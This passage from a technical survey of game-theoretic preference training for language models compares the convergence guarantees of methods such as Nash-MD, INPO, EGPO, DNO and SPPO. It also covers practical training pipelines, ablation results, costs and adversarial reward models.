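The average of the policies behaves much better, and the reason is the regret. This is how much more often the best single response would have won, summed over all $T$ rounds, than the policies that training actually used:

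$$\text{Reg}(T) = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(\pi_t \succ \pi_t)\big]$$

A policy beats itself half the time, so the second term is always ½. Dividing by $T$ shows that no rival can beat the average policy more than $\tfrac12 + \text{Reg}(T)/T$ of the time. With $n$ possible responses and a step size suited to the length of the run, multiplicative weights keeps the regret below $\sqrt{(T \log n)/2}$. The average policy's exploitability is then at most $\sqrt{\log n/(2T)}$, which shrinks as $T$ grows.

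With three responses, 220 rounds are enough to guarantee an exploitability of at most 5 percentage points. The same formula gives 230,000 rounds when the choices are all possible 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, roughly $1/T$, for the easier case in which one option beats all the others by a clear margin and no preference between the other options is as strong.

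This is average-iterate convergence. To use the average policy, a team would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the networks' parameters takes much less storage, but the resulting network generally doesn't produce the average distribution over responses. Munos and colleagues tested parameter averaging in Nash-EMA, where the opponent's parameters are a moving average of past ones, and describe it as only an approximation of the mixture.

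Swamy and colleagues saw circling in a neural policy too. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on a preference in which each direction of travel lost to the directions just ahead of it, as in rock-paper-scissors around a circle. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles, so the policies matched the equilibrium on average. Instead of that average, the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy.

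### An opponent between the policy and the reference

Developers usually want to deploy the final model, so they need last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues proved a result of this kind for Nash-MD, an algorithm whose opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

$$\rho_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$$

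The mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The next policy moves from this mixture towards the responses that beat it:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \rho_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_t\,P(y \succ \rho_t)\big)$$

This method uses the shared update rule with a different opponent. Munos and colleagues use the step size $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, which gives the reference a weight of $2/(t+2)$ in the mixture. If we count from $t=0$, the first opponent is the reference and the first update is the same as IPO's. The reference's weight falls to a third by $t=4$ and to 2% by $t=98$, so the method gradually turns into self-play.

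The target is the equilibrium of the regularised game, $\pi^*_\tau$. Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2$$

The penalty shrinks the distance by the factor $1-\eta_t\tau$, and the finite step size adds at most $2\eta_t^2$. With a constant step size, the bound falls quickly but levels off at $2\eta/\tau$. The decreasing step size avoids that floor and gives, after $T$ steps,

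$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, it takes about 8,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 between the policy and the equilibrium. At that divergence, a rival's win rate against the policy could still differ from its win rate against the equilibrium by up to 22 percentage points. Reducing that limit to 5 points requires 160,000 steps under the bound. The reference policy's own divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 here, so for the first 159 steps the bound is no tighter than the limit that holds without training.

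Actual training runs have few rounds. The policies trained against the vector judge, described earlier, went through three rounds. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) trained each method in its language-model comparison for ten epochs, or passes over the prompts. An epoch contains many gradient steps, but each is a noisy update based on a few sampled responses, whereas each step in the theorem exactly updates the probability of every response to every prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a practical run gets close to the equilibrium.

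It doesn't show that the run fails either, because the bound describes the worst case. In the three-response example with $\tau = 0.1$ and the equal mix as reference, the divergence is only 0.011 before any training.

### The current policy, with a penalty

Sampling from Nash-MD's geometric mixture requires combining two models during text generation. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left Nash-MD out of the language-model experiments in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* mainly for this reason. They estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours.

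Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues, uses the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. SPO does the same, but INPO keeps the KL penalty, which is enough to stop the circling. In the three-response example with $\eta = 4$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the policy spirals inwards and settles within about ten steps near $(0.403, 0.313, 0.284)$, the equilibrium of the regularised game.

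Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy's duality gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. For the last policy they prove

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \le \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2(T+1)}, \qquad C = \max(B\tau, 1)$$

where $B$ is the largest value that $|\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))|$ can take for any response and any policy that training might reach. Even with $C=1$ the bound is four times Nash-MD's, so a guaranteed divergence of 0.1 takes 32,000 steps. INPO is cheaper per step but has a weaker guarantee. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the assumption about $B$ and that doing so isn't straightforward.

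*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) relies on a much faster rate, which Sokota and colleagues had proved for magnetic mirror descent. That method pulls the policy towards the reference policy and is, in theory, the same update with a rescaled step size. If the step size $\eta$ is at most $\tau/L^2$, where $L$ measures how sharply payoffs change with the policy, each step multiplies the bound on the distance to the regularised equilibrium by $1/(1+\eta\tau)$. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially. With $L=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and the largest permitted step, the bound halves about every 70 steps. With $\tau=0.01$, both the penalty and the largest permitted step are ten times smaller, and halving takes about 6,900 steps.

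A strong penalty therefore speeds up convergence but shifts the equilibrium. In the example, always giving $y_1$ beats the regularised equilibrium, $(0.403, 0.313, 0.284)$, 51.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues object that such a policy doesn't accurately represent people's preferences. Their method, MPO, first solves the regularised game, then makes the solution the new reference policy and solves the game again.

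The method can settle only at an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose a policy that gives every response some probability is both the reference and the solution. The equilibrium condition then becomes

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big)$$

which can hold only if every response has the same win rate against $\pi$. That win rate must be ½, so no rival beats the policy. In the example, each move of the reference roughly halves the divergence from the original equilibrium, from 0.024 to 0.013 and then to 0.007. After the second move the best rival wins 50.6% of the time.

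In COMAL, Liu and colleagues use the same idea, which they trace to the "conceptual prox-method" in optimisation. They change the reference only when training in the current regularised game stops making progress. Their practical version uses INPO to solve each game.

Wang and colleagues prove that the distance to the nearest equilibrium of the original game falls each time the reference moves and converges to zero, but their main theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. Tiapkin and colleagues describe COMAL's guarantee as asymptotic too. Moving the reference also weakens the penalty's protection, because after several moves it no longer keeps the policy near the supervised model, where the judge is probably most accurate.

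Tiapkin and colleagues' method keeps the original penalty and reference policy and adds a second penalty for distance from a recent policy. The second penalty stabilises training, but the target is still the equilibrium of the regularised game.

### An opponent one step ahead

Self-play cycles because each update optimizes against a policy that is about to change. A better opponent would be the policy as it will be after the update, which isn't available yet, but an algorithm can estimate it.

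Extragradient methods estimate it with a trial step. EGPO, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, first updates against the current policy to get a trial policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$. It then returns to $\pi_t$ and makes the real update with the trial policy as the opponent:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log \pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2}) + c$$

In the three-response example with no penalty and $\eta = 4$, the plain first step gives the trial policy, $(0.367, 0.301, 0.332)$. The real update starts again from the equal mix and gives $(0.375, 0.308, 0.318)$. It still lowers $y_2$, but by less than the plain step did, and it begins to lower $y_3$, as it should. The divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.024 to 0.021, whereas the plain step raised it to 0.027.

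For the regularised game with $n$ possible responses, Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected divergence satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T)\big] \le (1-\eta\tau)^T D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0) + \frac{4\sigma^2\log(3n)}{\tau}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the estimated win rates. The first term shrinks exponentially, and the second is a floor that more training doesn't lower.

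Both terms are a problem for a language model. The theorem requires a step size of at most $1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and three responses, the first term halves every 49 steps. With a million responses it halves every 14 million steps, and a language model can produce far more than a million. If each response's win rate is estimated from one comparison, $\sigma^2$ can be ¼, and the second term, the floor, is 22 for three responses. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would take about 220 comparisons for every response at every update.

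Zhou and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for the original game, assuming exact win rates and a uniform reference policy. If the penalty is small enough for the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$, the final policy has a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps that grows like $1/\varepsilon$. But a uniform policy is a poor reference for a language model, because it gives every possible string of text the same probability and so produces almost entirely gibberish.

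In simulations with few responses, EGPO was among the fastest methods and had its largest advantage when the penalty was weakest. With stronger penalties, INPO's update (ordinary mirror descent against the current policy) did about as well despite its weaker guarantee, so a method's proven rate does not always predict its actual speed.

Optimistic methods avoid the extra round of comparisons by estimating the next opponent from the last one. They assume that the win rates will change by about as much as they just did. Zhou and colleagues report that ONPO, which applies optimistic mirror descent to preference training, reaches a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game in a number of steps that grows like $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SPO. For a gap of 0.01, that is about one-hundredth as many steps, ignoring constants. Both guarantees apply only to the average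 policy.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove linear last-iterate convergence for an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, without a penalty and after an initial phase of oscillation. This is the strongest rate for the original game, but it requires some equilibrium to give every possible response a positive probability, which is unlikely for language models. The three-response example meets this requirement, but it no longer does if we add a response that loses to all the others. The earlier example of a Smith set with four members also fails to meet it, because its equilibrium gives $y_4$ zero probability.

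The oscillation may also last a long time. The bound on its length grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability, a factor of about 6,200 even in the three-response example, though earlier bounds were exponentially worse. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the last policy of this kind of algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games with only two moves.

### What the guarantees cover

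The table compares the guarantees. All rates ignore logarithmic factors, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, and "exact" means each update uses the true win rates.

| Method | Opponent | Target game | Which policy converges | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | Original | Average | Gap falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Antisymmetric judge |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and reference | Regularised | Last | KL falls as $1/T$ | Exact |
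| INPO | Current policy | Regularised | Last | KL falls as $1/T$ | Exact; log-ratios to the reference stay within $B$ |
| MPO | Current policy | Regularised | Last | Linear | Exact; small step size |
| MPO, COMAL | Current policy, with a moving reference | Original | Last | None in the main theorem | Solves a series of regularised games |
| ONPO | Forecast from the previous step | Original | Average | Gap falls as $1/T$ | Exact |
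| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Forecast from the previous step | Original | Last | Linear after an initial phase | Exact; some equilibrium uses every response |
| EGPO | Trial policy | Regularised | Last | Linear, down to a noise floor | Step size shrinks as responses multiply |
| EGPO | Trial policy | Original | Last | Gap falls as $1/T$ | Exact; uniform reference |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Current policy, with a second penalty | Regularised | Last | $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons | Regularity conditions on the network |

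Papers by overlapping teams report different convergence guarantees for MPO. Zhou and colleagues list its convergence to the original equilibrium as only asymptotic, while Chen and colleagues list a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$. This rate follows from the linear rate for the regularised game if the reference stays uniform and the penalty is set very low from the start, so it may describe a different way of running the method.

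*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a version of mirror descent whose convergence rate depends on how closely the preferences follow an additive structure, as they do when each response has a score. To get that rate, a team has to set the step size using the same property, which it wouldn't normally know in advance.

Most of these proofs use exact win rates, but real training estimates them from sampled responses. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) explains how much this can slow convergence. If each player sees only its own payoff, the average policy's error can shrink like $t^{-1/2}$ over $t$ rounds of play, but the last policy's can shrink only like $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 400 rounds at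 the first rate, 8,000 at the second and 160,000 at the third. The paper's algorithm achieves the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for the last policy when each player also sees the opponent's move.

Preference training has this information, since both responses in a comparison are available. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves a rate that is also the best possible in the number of moves, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier guarantee grew with the square of that number. Both results are for tables with a separate probability for each move, so they don't extend directly to a language model.

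Unlike a tabular policy, a neural policy shares its parameters across prompts and responses, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of many others. The objective is no longer concave in the parameters, and Tiapkin and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium without further assumptions.

They add such assumptions and prove last-iterate convergence with sampled comparisons. Their conditions hold for a simple table of probabilities and for some richer classes of policy, with an error term for what the class can't represent, but real networks may not meet them. The proof also requires batches that grow during training. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a single prompt and $1/\varepsilon^4$ across many prompts. In their synthetic experiment with neural policies, every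 established method they tested, including EGPO, had periods in which the policy moved away from the equilibrium.

Many of the algorithms also define each new policy as the one that exactly minimizes a loss function, but in practice training takes only a limited number of gradient steps towards it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors accumulate from one round to the next. They designed EGPO so that each update is a single gradient step, which removes this source of error but not the others.

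None of these theorems accounts for systematic errors in a learned judge. They either treat the judge's probabilities as the true payoffs or assume that any noise averages out to zero. Extra samples reduce such noise, but they don't correct a judge that consistently prefers longer responses. Position bias can also undermine the symmetry argument behind self-play, because a policy compared with itself may no longer win half the time. If the judge's errors have moved the equilibrium, an algorithm with a faster convergence rate still converges to the wrong policy.

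## From algorithm to training run

The updates described so far set a new probability for every possible response, which nobody can do for a language model. Training can only sample some responses, have the judge compare them and take gradient steps on parameters that all responses share. One way to approximate the ideal update is to use the judge's verdict as a reward for reinforcement learning. The other is to work out how the update should change the relative probabilities of two sampled responses, then train the model to match that change.

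### The judge's verdict as a reward

Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient, is the neural-network version of Nash-MD. For each prompt, the policy writes a response $y$ and the opponent writes $y'$. The method then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

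The gradient at the front is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and the bracket sets the size and sign of the step. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the policy is twice as likely as the reference to produce $y$. If the judge gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning, the bracket is $0.3 - 0.07 = 0.23$ and $y$ becomes more likely. If the chance is 20%, the bracket is $-0.3 - 0.07 = -0.37$ and $y$ becomes less likely.

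Subtracting ½ doesn't change the average update, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own responses, but it does reduce noise. Without the subtraction, updates would raise the probability of even a losing response, and the difference between good and bad responses would emerge only over many samples. PPO usually trains an extra network, the value network, to predict what to subtract. In self-play, the number is known in advance to be ½, because a policy beats itself half the time.

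Nash-MD's opponent is a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference model. Sampling from it exactly would require a sum over all complete responses, so implementations mix the two models' next-token scores instead. Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer*, part of the open training library TRL, does this with a default weight of one half. This approximates the mixture in the theorem, because it normalises after every token rather than once over whole responses.

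### Removing the normalising constant

Policy-gradient methods need new responses after every small update. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) prefer "batched on-policy" training, in which the current policy generates responses to a large set of prompts and is then trained on them for many steps. This requires a loss that the updated policy minimizes.

The difficulty is the constant $c$ in the shared update rule, which depends on every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt. With the current policy as the opponent, subtracting the rule for $y'$ from the rule for $y$ gives

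$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} + \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} + \eta\big[P(y\succ\pi_t) - P(y'\succ\pi_t)\big]$$

and $c$ has cancelled, just as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO. For any candidate policy $\pi$, define

$$h_t(\pi; y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

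The updated policy is the one for which $h_t$ equals $\eta$ times the difference in win rates, for every pair.

Estimating those win rates would take many comparisons per response. INPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs only one comparison per pair. The current policy writes two responses, the judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and training minimises the average of

$$\Big(h_t(\pi; y_w, y_l) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2$$

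A constant target of $\eta/2$ works because the policy has to fit all the pairs at once. For a single pair that $y$ wins with probability $p$, the expected loss is smallest at $h_t = \eta(p - \tfrac12)$, which depends only on that pair. But $h_t$ is a difference between one number for $y$ and one for $y'$, so the policy can't fit every pair separately. The best compromise sets each response's number by its average result against all the others, which is its win rate against the policy.

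In the earlier three-response example, $y_1$ loses to $y_2$ in 61.7% of comparisons. But against the equal mix, $y_1$ wins 52.5% of the time and $y_2$ wins 47.5%, so INPO's loss raises the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by a factor of $e^{0.05\eta}$. This argument holds only if both responses come from the current policy.

Setting $\eta\tau = 1$ removes $\pi_t$ from $h_t$ and leaves the IPO loss. With a fixed dataset, IPO trains the policy against a fixed opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that training with the same loss becomes self-play towards the judge's equilibrium if the current policy generates both responses and the judge labels them.

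*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which shares its full name with the SPO algorithm of Swamy and colleagues but comes from another team. SPPO drops the penalty towards the original reference and gives each response its own target:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

$\hat P$ is an estimated win rate. In the algorithm as described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the policy samples $K$ responses and the judge compares each with all the others. A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely in absolute terms. A loss on pairs alone can't ensure this, because the policy can lower this loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls further.

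SPPO replaces the logarithm of the normalising constant with $\eta/2$ instead of cancelling the constant. In the three-response example with $\eta = 4$, this approximation is off by only 0.003. With $\eta = 100$, the three target probabilities would add up to 4.4, which no policy can match. The SPPO paper lists the approximation among its limitations. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises a different part of the target, the estimated win rate's distance from ½, and adjusts that distance for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

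### From DNO's loss to DPO's

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, fits the same differences in win rate with a cross-entropy loss. Let

$$\Delta = \frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big], \qquad \Delta^* = P(y\succ\pi_t) - P(y'\succ\pi_t)$$

The loss is

$$-\sigma(\Delta^*)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(-\Delta^*)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

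and it is smallest when $\Delta = \Delta^*$, which is the update without a penalty towards the original reference. If $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ were 1, the second term would vanish and leave $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. This is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1/\eta$ and the current policy as the reference, and the practical version of DNO uses it.

The approximation is inaccurate without adjustment. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $\Delta^*$ can't exceed 1 and $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ can't exceed 0.73. Tsai and colleagues explain that the original method multiplies both the win rates and $1/\eta$ by a constant, which leaves the ideal policy unchanged. With a constant of 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives $\sigma(5) = 0.993$. The method also discards pairs whose responses are close in quality.

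DNO's full loss is lowest when the policy separates two responses by the right amount, which is larger for a clear preference than for a slight one. The simpler DPO loss keeps falling as the responses move further apart. If a pair always appears in the same order, only the end of training stops the policy from separating them further.

### One round of practical DNO

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version and applied it to two small open models, which they call students. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000, and they used a third in each of three rounds. A round goes like this:

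1. The student writes five responses to each prompt.
2. GPT-4o, the teacher, adds a response of its own.
3. GPT-4o rates all six in a single query, from 0 to 6, against a rubric that covers relevance, correctness and concision.
4. A program pairs every response rated 5 or 6 with every response rated at least two points lower. One point is enough when a student's response beats the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly.
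5. The program adds some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's training set and 15% of the one before.
6. The student trains on these pairs once with the DPO loss and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference is a frozen copy of the student from the start of the round.
7. The trained student writes the next round's responses and becomes the new reference.

Suppose the student's five responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the teacher's scores 5. The 6 beats the 4, both 3s and, by the relaxed rule, the teacher's response. The student's 5 and the teacher's 5 each beat both 3s. This prompt therefore yields eight pairs, and the student's responses win six of them.

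The pipeline uses ratings instead of the theory's win rates, and a two-point gap on the rubric does not correspond to a fixed difference in win rate. Ratings may also depend on the other responses in the query. For one student, the teacher's average rating fell from 4.86 in the first round to 4.26 in the third, although the teacher's responses never changed. The prompts differed between rounds, so harder prompts could also explain the drop.

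The guarantee also applies to a mixture of the policies from all rounds, but Tsai and colleagues, like most developers, evaluated single checkpoints rather than the mixture. The theoretical algorithm starts from a uniform policy over all responses, whereas the practical one starts from a model already trained to follow instructions. Because the reference changes every round, no penalty keeps the student close to the original model.

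### What remains of the game

Online DPO was already close to this procedure. It trains on pairs from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. Tsai and colleagues list the differences:

| | Online DPO | Practical DNO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | Two from the policy | Five from the policy, one from a teacher |
| Judging | Pick the better one | Rate all six on a rubric |
| Training pairs | The pair itself | All pairs with a wide enough margin |
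| New responses | For each small batch of prompts | Once per round |
| Earlier pairs | Not reused | Partly reused |
| Reference | Fixed | Reset each round |
| Loss | DPO | DPO |

Repeated DPO can still be a way to play the game, even though the table includes no equilibrium and the DPO loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which the game was meant to avoid. If a true pairwise judge labels random pairs from the current policy, with no teacher or margin filter, and the reference resets each round, then each round fits Bradley-Terry scores that match every response's average win rate against the current policy. The policy stops changing only when all the scores are equal. If it still gives every response some probability at that point, it is at an equilibrium of the original game, as with MPO, even when preferences form a cycle.

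Training may never settle at the equilibrium. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, a full round of DPO moves the policy from an equal mix to $(0.67, 0.09, 0.24)$, which is much further from the equilibrium of $(0.383, 0.383, 0.233)$ than the equal mix was. Still, the example shows that the game depends more on where the responses come from and how the judge compares them than on the loss.

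Practical DNO changes both. If ratings form a fixed scale, always giving the highest-rated response is an equilibrium, so the ideal solution is the same as maximising the rating. Tsai and colleagues describe the method as an iterative, on-policy form of DPO and acknowledge that they did not test how it handles cyclic preferences.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

To see which components matter, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student. They tested each version on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. GPT-4o was both the judge and the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate statistically adjusted for response length.

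| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always counted as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowers the length-controlled score by 6 to 9 points. The last variant started from a different checkpoint, and it scores 9.9 points lower than a matched run. Pairs that the student wins probably matter more as training goes on. The student's responses averaged 1.58 points below the teacher's in the first round but 0.26 above by the third, so a rule that always favours the teacher mislabels many pairs by that stage.

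The number of responses sampled per prompt had little effect on the length-controlled win rate. It stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% with one, three, five or seven responses, although the number of training pairs ranged from 6,733 to 68,819. Changing the minimum margin from one point to five moved the win rate by at most 2.4 points.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Most of the losses nearly disappear in the raw win rates, and the full method wrote the longest responses, so its lead depends on a length correction that nobody has validated for responses this long. Tsai and colleagues also trained each variant only once. The margin experiment used separate scripts and a cap on training steps, and its run with the standard margin scored 37.7%, about 6 points below the full method in the table. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older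 baseline by 5 to 10 points. Implementation differences can therefore change scores as much as the components do.

Tsai and colleagues did not run a more basic comparison, training a model on the first round's pairs alone for an equal number of steps. Their results therefore can't separate the benefit of repeated rounds from that of one round of good teacher ratings. Without the teacher's responses, the method scored almost the same as ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset (36.97% against 37.02%), though the two runs had different data and training budgets.

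### Cost and moving parts

A fine-tuned judge replaces the reward model of the standard RLHF pipeline, so the number of stages stays the same. The larger differences are in what has to run during the last stage:

| Method | Models involved in training the policy | Judging per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | One score per response |
| Nash-MD-PG | Policy, reference, judge | One comparison per pair |
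| SPPO | Policy, previous policy | $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons |
| INPO | Policy, previous policy, reference | One comparison per pair |
| Practical DNO | Policy, previous policy | One query for $K+1$ ratings |

In SPPO, INPO and practical DNO, the judge runs before each round of training begins, so it needn't stay in memory during training. A team can also compute the frozen models' log-probabilities in advance. Tsai and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so the model with those weights switched off served as the reference. But the savings over PPO come from training in batches on stored pairs, so DPO has them too.

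The three rounds took 35 to 45 hours in total. Generation and training took 27 to 36 of those hours on four A100 GPUs, or 108 to 144 GPU-hours. The run also made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the teacher's responses and half to rate responses. One call rated all six responses to a prompt. Comparing them in pairs would have taken 15 calls per prompt, or about 960,000 in total, and 1.9 million if each pair were judged in both orders. There was no PPO run to compare these figures with.

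Using larger open models instead of GPT-4o as the annotator is cheaper, and the two students kept 62% and 82% of their gains in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o.

### Responses the policy never tries

All these methods learn only from responses that somebody samples. If the policy almost never gives an excellent response, the judge never sees it, and self-play can't discover that it would win. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make INPO extremely slow. They construct a game in which, if INPO uses $n$ samples in each of $T$ rounds and

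$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round. With $\tau = 0.01$, nearly 1.8 billion samples would still fail nine times out of ten. A weak penalty makes the problem worse because the equilibrium can then rely heavily on responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

The proposed remedy, ENPO, adds a term to the iterative loss that stabilizes the update by rewarding the new policy for giving the previous policy's responses high probability. It also adds an explorer, a separate policy that generates responses where the existing data leave the most uncertainty about the new policy. ENPO's guarantee does not depend exponentially on $1/\tau$, but the theoretical version needs about $t^3$ comparisons in round $t$, or about a million in round 100 alone.

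A lighter version, DENPO, approximates the explorer without a separate search. Nan and colleagues compared it with INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds and three training runs per setting. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o mini as judge, where the untrained model scored 34.8%:

| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
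| Twice the default | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Four times | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| Eight times | 30.2% | 58.3% |

DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the default step size. Because it tolerates larger steps, its best setting beats INPO's best by 4.6 points. This gain could come from the steadying term as much as from exploration, since the comparison changes both, along with the number of responses and the filtering of pairs. A reward model supplied the training preferences, so preference cycles did not affect the result.

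The experiment also shows that ordinary training can be far from the worst case. INPO's default setting was $\tau = 0.0025$, for which the theorem allows failure even after $10^{41}$ samples, yet INPO improved the model substantially in three rounds. The starting model presumably gave good responses often enough for self-play to find them. At the default step size, $\eta \approx 133$, the exact update would make a response that wins 60% of the time about 600,000 times more likely relative to one that wins 50%. One pass over the data is unlikely to come close to a change that large.

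### Who uses these methods

Open software exists for at least one of these algorithms, Nash-MD. The trainer in Hugging Face's *TRL* library accepts either a pairwise judge or a reward model, and its settings extend those of the library's online DPO trainer. The first example in its instructions uses a reward model. By August 2026, *TRL* listed the Nash-MD, online DPO and PPO trainers as experimental, but not the ordinary DPO trainer. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of practical DNO, and no independent re-implementation, before their own.

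Researchers at large companies have contributed to the research, including Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several of INPO's developers at Tencent AI Lab. But a research paper is not evidence that a company trains its products this way. The open recipes described in the background section, those of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Rufus-Air, use DPO or a reward model for their preference stage.

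## Games with other players: a judge that learns, a second mover, many opponents

In the training methods described so far, one language model usually plays both sides while the judge stays fixed. Other designs train the judge as an opponent, let one policy see the other's response before replying, add more opponents, or have the opponent write the prompts. Another leaves the model unchanged and solves the game separately for each prompt. Each change affects what an equilibrium guarantees, and some of these designs no longer guarantee winning at least half the time.

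### A reward model as the opponent

As training moves the policy away from the responses its reward model learned from, teams usually collect new human comparisons. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, proposed updating the reward model without new annotation by making it the policy's opponent. The two players take turns, and they want opposite things from the same quantity:

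$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The gold responses are a fixed set of good answers. The policy is trained to score well compared with them, and the reward model is trained to score them further above the policy's responses. The policy also has to stay close to the reference policy, and the reward model has to keep predicting the original human comparisons. Without that second constraint, the reward model could lower the policy's scores for any habit that distinguishes its responses from the gold ones, such as a stock opening phrase, whether or not people mind it.

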